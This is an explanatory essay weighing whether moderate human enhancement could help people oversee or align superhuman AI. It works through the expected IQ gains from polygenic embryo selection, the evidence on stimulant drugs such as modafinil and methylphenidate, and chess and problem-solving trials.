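# Whether enhancement within the human range could matter against superhuman AI

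## What the question asks and the argument for all or nothing

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities that no disease or injury has impaired. Examples include taking a stimulant before an exam and choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the hope of a cleverer child. Philosophers have debated enhancement for decades, mainly asking whether it is fair, safe or compatible with a good human life. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has added the more practical question of whether there is any point in making people somewhat more capable if machines are going to outperform them at most mental work.

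Some technologists and investors who worry about uncontrollable AI think enhancement within the human range could matter. Vesoulis reports in *Unnatural Selection* that they are funding startups that aim to optimise human embryos genetically, mainly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence.

A treatment that moved a student from the middle of the class to near the top could change that student's life. But the same gain may be too small to notice next to a machine that outperforms everyone in every class. Whether it is too small depends on what the extra ability is for and on what "small" means, which isn't obvious.

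### Moderate and radical enhancement

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford (2021) quotes in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar defines moderate enhancement as improving significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and radical enhancement as improving them to levels that "greatly exceed" what is currently possible. A radical enhancement would have to far exceed his benchmarks, which are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. The review of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of his examples of radical enhancement, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more creatively than anyone now can.

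Agar admits that the boundary is vague. Blackford's borderline case is a sprinter who takes a drug and runs 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, somewhat faster than Bolt's record of 9.58. A sprinter whose implanted machinery gave them the acceleration of a cheetah would clearly be past the boundary.

Agar approves of moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement because he thinks people would lose much of what they value in human life. His objection does not depend on AI, so one can use his definitions without accepting his verdict.

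Both definitions refer to the current human range, the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance on a task. The range depends on whether one counts training. Hardly anyone plays chess like a grandmaster without years of study, so the range among trained players reaches much higher than the range among beginners.

### Small steps and human endpoints

The phrase "within the human range" can describe a small increment, which leaves a person only a little abler than they would have been, or an endpoint no higher than the best living humans. People often switch between these meanings, but an enhancement could make someone far abler than they would have been without taking them past the best living humans.

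If an intervention turned a child who would have grown up with average ability into a world-class scientist, the gain would be huge, but the enhancement would be moderate by Agar's definition because living people already have that level of ability. Such an intervention is somewhat plausible. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, an essay in favour of engineering the genomes of future children, claims that existing genetic data are probably already good enough to make a "world-class intellect" likely, and that the missing pieces are in stem-cell biology. A technology that did this for thousands of children would transform the supply of first-rate scientists without producing minds of an unfamiliar kind.

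The reverse also happens. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" as a modest improvement. That improvement would be modest for Einstein but enormous for almost anyone else, and by Agar's definition it falls somewhere in the grey area.

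Some advocates classify methods only by how much intelligence they add. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* defines a weak method as one that adds less than one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a population. A medium method adds 1 to 2.5 SDs and a strong one adds more, though the FAQ calls these cutoffs arbitrary. An average person who gained 3 SDs would have received strong amplification, but about one person in 740 is already at or above that level. Agar would call the same change moderate.

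### What IQ points and Elo ratings measure

Most of the numbers in this debate are IQ points. To build the scale, test makers give the test to a large sample of people and convert the raw scores to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. An IQ therefore shows where someone ranks among other people. It doesn't show that one mind is twice as able as another, just as finishing tenth in a race doesn't mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished fifth.

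Equal gaps on the IQ scale need not be equal differences in ability either. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one method for identifying learning disabilities, argues that IQ scores lie "at best" on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both 15 points, but they may not be the same difference in ability. This matters when enhancement advocates compare such steps. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, going from 130 to 160 adds much more to a person's expected benefit to the world than going from 100 to 130. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people at those levels go on to do, which the scale doesn't measure, and the FAQ marks it "citation needed".

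Very high IQ figures come from extending a statistical model far beyond the people who supplied its data. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the enhancement advocate tsvibt proposes creating many people 7 SDs above the mean, an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, roughly one person in a trillion scores that high, and only about eight billion people are alive. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) describes a plan to repeat embryo selection until IQs rise "up into the 300s". An IQ of 300 corresponds to about one person in 10^40. No test could establish a rank like that, because no population is large enough to rank anyone that high.

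On the same bell curve, the most able of eight billion people should be a little over 6 SDs above the mean, so the target of 7 SDs is less than one SD above the top of the living population. Rank alone isn't enough to determine whether that is "close to" what is currently possible or "greatly exceeds" it. One would have to know what a person at 7 SDs could do.

IQ is a poor measure for machines for much the same reason. An AI system that answers every question correctly has exceeded the range of the test by an unknown amount.

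Chess has a better ruler, at least for chess. Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo, are numbers whose differences predict results. Let the gap be the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. Equal players have a gap of zero and an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has a gap of −100 and an expected score of 0.64, and a 200-point advantage raises the score to 0.76. Every additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a player who is 400 points behind has an expected score of about 0.09, and one who is 800 behind has about 0.01.

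If a player gains 100 rating points, their expected score against a former equal rises from 50 percent to 64 percent, which is a big change in tournament results. Against an opponent who was 1,000 points stronger, their expected score almost doubles, from about 0.3 percent to about 0.6 percent, but they still lose nearly every game.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. It was superhuman at one task, but the worry behind the present debate is about AI that outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Writers usually call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, when it is far ahead, superintelligence. No Elo scale covers all that work, and ratings from different pools of players can't be compared. The Elo formula also applies only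 to contests, and much of what people might want extra ability for is not a contest.

### Matching AI, overseeing it and solving alignment

If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No" to the most obvious hope, that enhanced people could do the same work as AI as well or as fast. It compares the idea to setting out in 1908 to build cyborg horses, which could not have kept up with the Model T even though a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle. Biology constrains any improvement to a brain, whereas developers can run AI faster and on more machines. It argues that brain-computer interfaces would not solve this, because if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster.

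Overseeing AI is a different job. It means checking what an AI system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it. An overseer does not always need to be able to do the work. Most people who can check a finished sudoku in a minute would need much longer to solve it. But checking may be worthless below some level of skill. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. It argues that today's AI researchers are in a similar position, unable to check whether an AI-written plan for making superintelligence safe would work.

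That kind of plan is the third thing enhancement might help with. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, and abler researchers might solve it before AI surpasses people. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), an essay on whether amplifying human intelligence would lower the risk of extinction from AI, describes this as Yudkowsky's main hope for enhancement. The alignment problem does not get harder each time a company releases a better model, although the time left to solve it gets shorter. If Anyone Builds It says enhanced researchers would need much less than parity with a superintelligence, only enough ability to work out how to build one that is truly aligned. They would also need years or decades to do it, which is why the site calls for AI development to stop first.

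Enhancement could also matter less directly, without anyone having to match AI. tsvibt suggests that if smarter people were already curing diseases and inventing things rapidly, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI.

### The argument in four steps

Here is the case for thinking that modest gains are beside the point:

1. Available enhancement leaves people within or near the human range.
2. AI is, or soon will be, far above that range, and it moves further in a year than enhancement moves people.
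3. Enhancement helps only so far as it closes the gap between people and AI.
4. So only radical enhancement could matter.

The first two premises are empirical, and the second depends heavily on timing. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Even *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, which is pro-engineering, grants that such methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. This delay counts just as heavily against radical enhancement of embryos, since a child with unprecedented genetic potential would still have to grow up. The conclusion leaves room for this, since it says only that radical enhancement *could* matter. If the aim is to match AI, even radical enhancement may turn out to be worth nothing.

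The third premise is where most of the disagreement ought to be. For matching AI it is true by definition, because matching AI just is closing the gap, and the chess figures show how little a partial closing buys. For oversight and alignment it needs an argument. One can see why from a calculation in *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*. Suppose a method adds half an SD to everyone who uses it, and a random tenth of the population does. Among the users, people with IQs of 160 or more become about seven times as common, and in the whole population about 1.6 times as common. The typical gain is small, and the gap between the best human and the best AI has barely moved. But there are far more people of a kind who are now very rare, and if alignment research is short of such people, that is a real benefit. (It assumes that the method works equally well on people who are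 already exceptional, and that the extra talent does not go into making AI more powerful.)

A defender of all or nothing can give up the third premise and still reach the conclusion with a different argument. According to tsvibt, surviving AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive can solve in the few decades available. This is why tsvibt sets a target of 7 SDs and dismisses cognition-enhancing drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". The required level depends on the difficulty of the problem and hardly at all on the capability of AI. If that level is above everyone alive, raising people to somewhere below it achieves nothing, however many IQ points they gain.

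That version is harder to refute, but it rests on a guess about where the threshold is. The 7-SD figure comes from how rare such people would be and a wish not to alter human development more than necessary, not from a measurement of how hard alignment is, which nobody has. One can, however, check whether ability makes a difference below the supposed threshold. If somewhat more able people already catch more of an AI system's errors, or get further with alignment research, than their slightly less able colleagues, then small gains are worth something even below the threshold. If they all fail alike, the case for a threshold gets stronger.

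## How much embryo selection can raise intelligence

Embryo selection is a good test of the first premise of the all-or-nothing argument, that available enhancement leaves people within or near the human range, because companies already sell it as a way to have a cleverer child. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, quotes the pitch of the founder of one such company, the New York startup Nucleus Genomics: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too." Nucleus advertises a 14-point difference in IQ between embryos. A couple with ten healthy embryos, which is a lot, could expect to gain about half of that.

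### From IVF to a ranked list

Embryo selection starts with ordinary IVF. A woman takes hormones that ripen many eggs at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and an embryologist fertilises them in a dish. About five days later, the surviving embryos are hollow balls of cells. The embryologist cuts a hole in each embryo's outer shell, removes a few cells and freezes the embryo while a laboratory reads the cells' DNA.

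Clinics already take samples like this for medical reasons. Testing before implantation can find hereditary disorders and chromosome abnormalities, as HFEA (2024), the UK's fertility regulator, explains. The new step is to use the same DNA to calculate a polygenic score, which is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

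Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is that variant's weight. Researchers get the weights from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which compares the DNA of a very large number of people with their test results and estimates how strongly each variant is associated with a higher or lower result. Each weight is tiny. According to Komando, Nucleus reads more than 7 million positions in each embryo's DNA, accepts data on up to 20 embryos and charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF.

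The parents then look at the scores and choose an embryo, which the clinic thaws and transfers to the uterus. Nobody edits its DNA, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway. This limits how much selection can raise intelligence.

### Why only differences between siblings count

All the embryos in a batch have the same parents and would grow up in the same home, so a score is useful for choosing among them only if it predicts differences between siblings. A score that predicts well among unrelated people may be much worse at predicting those differences.

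Suppose a variant makes parents a little more likely to stay in education, and educated parents read to their children more. Children who inherit the variant would then also tend to be read to more, so a GWAS of unrelated people would link the variant to higher test results even if it had no effect on the child's own brain. In that case, it would be useless for choosing among one couple's embryos, because the parents would read the same amount to any of them. Polygenic scores can also pick up differences between populations that are unrelated to the effects of genes.

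Emily Merchant, writing for UC Davis, reports that the latest polygenic score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings.

Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so chance determines which sibling gets the higher genetic score, much like random assignment in a clinical trial. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, the variants in the score, or others inherited with them, are probably responsible.

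There is less variation to select from within a family than in the whole population, though. About half the genetic variance in a population is between families and half is among siblings. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the standard deviation of scores among siblings is about √0.5, or 0.71, times that in the population. The fraction is somewhat lower if people tend to have children with partners who are genetically similar to them on the trait.

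### The expected gain

The average gain over a random embryo from the same couple is:

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 0.71 × δ × 15

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It measures how far the best of n embryos is above the batch average. Multiplying by 0.71 converts that lead from sibling standard deviations to population standard deviations. The within-family effect, δ, is how many standard deviations ability rises between siblings for each standard deviation of polygenic score. Multiplying by 15 converts the result to IQ points.

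The best current estimate of δ is 0.448. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, so the top embryo's score is about 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 population standard deviations above the family's average. Its expected ability is 1.09 × 0.448 = 0.49 standard deviations above that average, or 7.3 IQ points. The last column below uses a more cautious δ of 0.355.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with δ = 0.448 | Gain with δ = 0.355 |
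|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.4 | 12.2 |

A gain of 7.3 IQ points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. That is worth having, but it is far from the top of the human range. Selecting from even a hundred embryos gives a gain of less than one standard deviation, so embryo selection is still a weak method by the cutoffs that advocates of enhancement use.

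Returns diminish quickly because an extra embryo helps only if it beats all the others. The second embryo has an even chance of being the best so far. The eleventh has one chance in eleven, and when it does win, it usually wins by a small margin. The first ten embryos give 7.3 points and the next ninety add only 4.6. To double the gain from ten embryos, a couple would need more than 500. (Repeated rounds of selection, or gene editing, would escape this limit, but they are different technologies and nobody can offer them to parents yet.)

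### Where the estimate comes from

Researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, published the figure of 0.448 in 2026. They built a polygenic score for general cognitive ability using UK Biobank, a large British health database. They built it without data from the siblings in the database so that they could test it on them.

The main test used 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry, all of whom had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. In the whole sample, an increase of one standard deviation in polygenic score was associated with an increase of 0.406 standard deviations in test score. Between siblings, the effect was 0.355, about 88 percent as large. A repeat of the analysis used 736 pairs of siblings and fraternal twins, aged 9 and 10, from ABCD, an American study of child development. These children had taken ten different tests, and the effect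 was 0.380 across families and 0.363 within them.

How does 0.355 become 0.448? The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so it is a rough measure of anyone's ability. People who took it twice got results that correlated at only 0.607. A bad night's sleep or a lucky guess has nothing to do with the variants in the score, so this noise makes the score look worse at predicting ability than it is. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of the test's reliability:

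0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

The American tests were more reliable, at 0.803, and the corrected effect there was 0.408. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 0.448. Carrying the statistical margin of error through the formula gives a range of about 6.5 to 8.1 points for ten embryos.

Some correction is clearly right, since parents who pay for selection care about their child's ability rather than the score on one five-minute test. But the method treats everything that changes between two sittings as noise and everything that stays the same as general intelligence, and a short verbal and numerical test could be reliably measuring something narrower. Reassuringly, a different approach, which uses statistical models to extract what several tests have in common, gave about 0.44 in both samples. Anyone who distrusts the correction can use 0.355, which still gives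 5.8 points from ten embryos.

A bigger worry is that outsiders can't check the score. All the researchers work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study. They withheld the details of how they built the score because it is a commercial product. According to the journal editor's note, all three reviewers at first wanted the full algorithm. Two eventually accepted the refusal, and the third strongly recommended rejection. The editor published the paper anyway while conceding that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. (One of the journal's associate editors consults for Herasight but, according to the note, had no part in the decision.)

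The researchers also ran the same tests on a second score, built with a standard method and largely from published data, and they report that their main conclusions hold for it too. This supports the claim that most of the predictive power remains within families. It gives much less support to the figure of 0.448, which depends on the secret score being as good as the company reports.

### Independent estimates

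The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of embryo screening who sells no such product, reached a similar number before Herasight's study came out. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* starts from a large study of siblings in which common genetic variants accounted for 14 percent of the variation in IQ. Gusev treats this as the most that any GWAS-based score could predict within families, however much data went into it. In a simulation of 100,000 families, each choosing the best of ten embryos, the average gain was about 6 points. The formula gives nearly the same result, 6.1 points, when δ is 0.37, the square root of 0.14.

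The 6 points were an upper bound. The scores available when Gusev wrote explained 4.9 percent of the variation, which gave a gain of about 3.5 points.

Most of the conflict between Herasight's figure and Gusev's ceiling arises because Herasight corrected for test error and Gusev did not. Herasight's corrected δ of 0.448 corresponds to 20 percent of the variation, which is above Gusev's ceiling of 14 percent, but its uncorrected 0.355 corresponds to 12.6 percent, just under the ceiling. If the tests behind the 14 percent were as noisy as the British one, the same correction would raise Gusev's ceiling to about 7.8 points from ten embryos. The two sides disagree less about the size of the gain than about whether it is worth having, though they still disagree about how close a real score can get to the maximum. Gusev scorned the idea that a clever new algorithm would make a big difference, while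 Herasight claims to have got most of the way to the maximum with one, plus better use of the data.

Gusev calls the gain "not very effective" and points out that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. No parent could detect a 6-point gain in a single child, but an average gain of that size can still matter across thousands of people.

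Another of Gusev's objections is harder to assess. In one analysis of UK Biobank, the effects of genetic variants on a child's own IQ were negatively correlated (−0.588) with the effects that the same variants appear to have through the parents. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that raise a child's IQ when the child carries them tend to lower it when the parents carry them, but Gusev suspects that an unknown source of confounding is distorting the results. A sibling comparison avoids much of the problem because it measures how the score works in the children themselves, but it doesn't show how the selected variants would affect those children's own children.

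The most optimistic serious estimate dates from 2014, when Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 11.5 IQ points. This is best read as a ceiling. The formula gives this figure if genes with additive effects account for half of the variation in IQ and the score captures all of them, which makes δ 0.71. No existing score comes close. Herasight's researchers cite recent work in which common and rare variants together plausibly explain 33 to 40 percent of the variation. A perfect score for those variants would give roughly 9 to 10 points. Better science could therefore add a few points to today's estimate, but it can't raise the gain from a single round of selection among ten embryos to 20 or 30 points.

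### The 14-point claim

Nucleus's number is compatible with the estimates above because it measures a different quantity. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a technical document that the company published on its new models in September 2026. The exact figure, 14.3 points, is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. By the company's own method, the highest-scoring embryo's advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points.

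The factor of two follows from the symmetry of the bell curve, since the worst of ten embryos is expected to be as far below the average as the best is above it. The other numbers also fit. Nucleus's model explained about 19 percent of the variation among family members, and using the square root of 0.19, which is 0.44, in the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos. Radar Digital reports a best-to-worst difference of 10.8 points for five embryos, half of which is 5.4, close to the 5.5 in the table.

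Without the test, couples would get an embryo more or less at random, or whichever looked healthiest under the microscope. Comparing their best embryo with their worst would make sense only if they would otherwise always get the worst. Gusev had already objected that this kind of comparison has "no correspondence to a real world action".

Herasight advertises more carefully. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the company entered the market with an IQ predictor worth 6 to 9 extra points. With Herasight's own δ, the formula gives that range for roughly 6 to 20 embryos. The essay also reports that Herasight called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, yet the two companies now expect almost the same gain from ten embryos. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because both profit from a high number and both tested their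 scores on siblings from UK Biobank.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), an American industry watchdog, has also objected to Nucleus's marketing. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the NAD found the company had overstated its accuracy on IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk, and that Nucleus will appeal. According to Radar Digital, the NAD also concluded that the company hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult.

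That conclusion is compatible with an average gain of 7 points, because siblings differ a lot in IQ and the score captures only part of the difference. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, which is fairly typical, parents who paid $6,000 to select the top-scoring embryo of ten would get a child with a higher IQ than a sibling from an unselected embryo only about two times in three.

All of these figures come from models and from adults and children who were not selected as embryos. Gusev mentions a partial check from 2019, in which Karavani and colleagues confirmed their theoretical predictions with data from real families with many children. Nobody has yet measured the IQs of children whose parents selected them this way. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so the oldest children it helped to select are still babies. According to Radar Digital, the American Society for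 Reproductive Medicine holds that the evidence is still too limited for clinics to offer polygenic screening.

### What reduces the gain in practice

The formula assumes that the top-scoring embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail, and then the couple has to try the second-best embryo, and then the third. If each transfer has an even chance of ending in a birth, the expected gain for a couple with ten embryos drops from 7.3 points to about 5.3. With five embryos, it drops from 5.5 to 3.1. The gain depends on how many of the embryos could have become babies, which nobody knows in advance.

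Even ten healthy embryos is "quite optimistic", according to Gusev, and the patients who need IVF most are often the ones who produce the fewest. Further cycles to collect more eggs are expensive and unpleasant, and each adds less than the one before.

Most parents will care about more than IQ. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus offers to screen for approximately 2,000 hereditary diseases along with traits such as height and intelligence. The embryo with the best IQ score will rarely also have the best health scores. If parents give equal weight to the IQ score and a single overall health score, and the two are unrelated, they get 71 percent of the possible gain on each. Choosing among ten embryos would then give 5.2 IQ points. With four equally weighted, unrelated goals, they would get half the possible gain on each,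 or 3.7 IQ points.

The compromise is smaller if the same variants are good for both. Herasight's researchers found that people with higher cognitive scores tended to have less heart and metabolic disease, even when compared with their siblings, although only the result for high blood pressure was statistically firm. There may also be trade-offs, since Gusev cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism. Herasight found no sign of more autistic symptoms in American children with high scores, but that analysis compared children from different families, so it is weaker evidence than the sibling results.

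The gain also depends on ancestry. The weights in a score come mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and the variants it uses are often markers located near the variants that affect intelligence. In other populations, these markers predict the causal variants less accurately. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept 89 percent of its effect among Hispanic children, 66 percent among African American children and 59 percent among East Asian children, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. If those losses carry over to siblings, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to about 4.8 for an African American couple and 4.3 for an East Asian one.

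In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi and Harpak found that scores for traits including educational attainment can vary in accuracy even among people who share an ancestry. Gusev notes that the score for education worked worst in the group with the highest socioeconomic status, and that a later study found the same pattern for IQ. If the pattern holds, the scores would be less accurate for the embryo selection industry's customers, who are mostly well off. That is still uncertain, since Herasight looked for a similar pattern in about 5,000 American children and found that neither family income nor parental education made a detectable difference.

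These losses multiply. If a couple has five embryos and a 50% chance of a birth from each transfer, and cares as much about their child's health as its intelligence, their expected gain is about 2.2 IQ points, or about 1.5 if they are African American.

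## How much drugs and training can raise adult performance

A child whose parents pick an embryo this year won't be doing research for more than two decades. The people who will check AI systems next year are already adults, so only something that works on adults can help them. The obvious candidates are stimulant drugs and training. Both have small average effects on general ability, but training can considerably improve the particular skill it teaches.

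### What stimulants do for rested people

Healthy people who take prescription drugs to think better mostly use modafinil, methylphenidate or amphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Brain cells signal to one another with chemicals such as dopamine and norepinephrine, which affect motivation and attention, and then reabsorb them. Methylphenidate blocks this reabsorption, so more dopamine and norepinephrine stay between the cells. Amphetamine also makes cells release extra dopamine. Modafinil blocks dopamine reabsorption only weakly, and pharmacologists are less sure how it works.

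*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies to test whether these drugs make people cleverer. In the studies, healthy, rested adults took one of the drugs or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention and self-control. On average, modafinil improved scores by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would take someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

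On an IQ scale, those effects would be about 2 and 3 points, but that conversion is generous. The tests were short laboratory tasks that each measured something much narrower than IQ. The volunteers were also mostly in their twenties and probably varied less than the general population, so the same improvement looks bigger when divided by their standard deviation.

Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 SDs, sustained attention by 0.42 and the ability to suppress a wrong response by 0.27, but it had no detectable effect on switching between tasks or on spatial working memory. Modafinil clearly improved only "updating" (keeping track of information as it changes), and removing a single experiment could change that result.

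Roberts and colleagues' results don't establish whether amphetamine improves cognition. The pooled estimate was 0.21, the same as for methylphenidate, but the experiments disagreed so much that the plausible range ran from −0.06 to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine has no effect on cognition and that researchers can probably stop investigating it, but these results don't quite support that conclusion.

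The averages for the other two drugs are more likely to be too high than too low. Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose when an experiment tried several, and the results closest to the drug's peak in the blood when it tested people at several times. They also left out 22 papers, many of which reported no effect, because the data weren't usable. But a single dose before a laboratory test can't show whether a drug helps someone get through a month of tedious work, which may be closer to what users want.

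Newer research has not strengthened the evidence that the drugs work. Repantis and colleagues (2020) tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* and found only a few benefits, all small and limited to particular abilities. A 2025 study states its result in its title, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. In *Doping im Schachsport*, a German review of doping in chess, Wessendorf (2026) argues that the memory gains in some studies are very probably a by-product of better concentration. According to the same review, high doses of caffeine work about as well as the prescription drugs.

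### Why tired people gain more

Modafinil helps sleep-deprived people more than rested people. Roberts and colleagues excluded sleep-deprived people, but they describe a 2010 meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues in which modafinil improved only attention in rested people and had larger effects on wakefulness, memory and planning in sleep-deprived people. *Sleep deprivation*, a June 2026 review, cites an experiment in which 400 milligrams of modafinil significantly reduced the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake.

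This is useful for a pilot or a doctor on a night shift, but most of the benefit is recovering ability that the person had the day before. Repeated doses did not stop performance from deteriorating over a long period without sleep, according to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*. *Sleep deprivation* warns that the drugs could also make people overconfident about how well they are thinking, which would be a bad side effect in someone whose job is to catch errors.

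### The chess trial

Laboratory memory tests are very different from difficult intellectual work. Chess is somewhat closer, and it has a rating scale. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke et al., 2017) reports a trial with 39 male tournament players. According to Quartz, their average IQ was 127 and their average Elo rating was about 1700, a decent club standard.

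Each man played on four days and took something different each day: modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. Neither he nor the experimenters knew which he had taken. Each day he played twenty games against the chess program Fritz 12, which the researchers had adjusted to his strength. According to McClain (2017), in *Proven*, the player had 15 minutes per game and the computer had six.

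The chess players spent significantly more time thinking per game on each of the three drugs than on placebo, so they lost more games by running out of time.

Over all 3,059 games, the players did not score significantly better on any of the drugs. After the researchers excluded the 183 games that players had lost on time, players on modafinil and methylphenidate scored significantly higher than players on placebo in the remaining 2,876. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, puts the gain at around 0.05 points per game, roughly the advantage of having the white pieces every time.

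Since Fritz was matched to each player, the players' normal score should have been close to 50 percent. If the drugs raised it to 55 percent, the Elo formula gives:

gain = 400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points

Other accounts of the trial give different figures. Wessendorf puts the gain at between 3.1 and 5.9 percent, depending on the drug. If those are percentage points, the gain is worth 22 to 41 Elo points. McClain reports that after adjusting for the slower play, the researchers found improvements of 15 percent for modafinil and 13 percent for methylphenidate. If a 15 percent improvement means scoring 57.5 points in a hundred games instead of 50, it is worth about 53 Elo points.

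All these figures depend on leaving out games or adjusting for how long they took. Leaving out the games lost on time is a serious problem because the drugs caused more of these losses, so excluding them makes the drugs look better than they are. Suppose a drug has no effect on a player's results, and he scores 50 points in 100 games with or without it. He loses 3 games on time on placebo and 7 on the drug. (These numbers are invented, but they match the trial's overall rate of 6 percent.) After the exclusions, his score is 50 out of 97 on placebo, or 51.5 percent, and 50 out of 93 on the drug, or 53.8 percent. The exclusions alone make the drug appear to raise his score by more than two percentage points, which is almost half the effect in the trial.

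The exclusion is also defensible, because a player who ran out of time in a winning position might have won at a slower time limit, and most serious chess is slower than the trial's games. Klaus Lieb, one of the trial's leaders, told McClain that the short games were a flaw and that other researchers need to replicate the result. Until they do, the best estimate of the gain is between zero and about 35 Elo points, and closer to zero at the time limit the trial used. Even 35 points is small compared with the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the leading chess programs, which is about 560 points by Wessendorf's figures.

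It is also unclear whether the players were thinking better or only for longer. The researchers wrote that the drugs make players more able or willing to spend time on a decision but don't seem to improve the quality of thinking "per time unit". Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* raises the possibility that a player could get the same benefit by deliberately slowing down, which the trial can't rule out.

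### More effort on a harder problem

Thinking for longer helps only if the extra thinking is good. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the knapsack problem, in which a person has to choose the most valuable combination of items that stays under a weight limit. Solving it well takes a system, because there are too many combinations to try them all, and taking the items with the most value per unit of weight often gives the wrong answer.

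Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo. At each visit they tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best solution in about half of their attempts.

People worked harder on the drugs. Those on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt, and people on dextroamphetamine did so seven more times. The increases on modafinil were too small to be statistically reliable. But people's chance of finding the best solution did not change significantly on the drugs, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly.

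Bowman and colleagues describe this as a drop in the quality of effort, which they measured as the value gained per move. That measure partly repeats the previous result, since anyone who makes more moves and ends up with the same knapsack gains less per move. Stronger evidence that something went wrong is that the first full knapsack people put together on the drugs had fewer items in common with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically from the start. The drugs reduced people's efficiency more than the quality of their answers, though, since the loss in final value was very small, apparently about 0.3 percent of the maximum.

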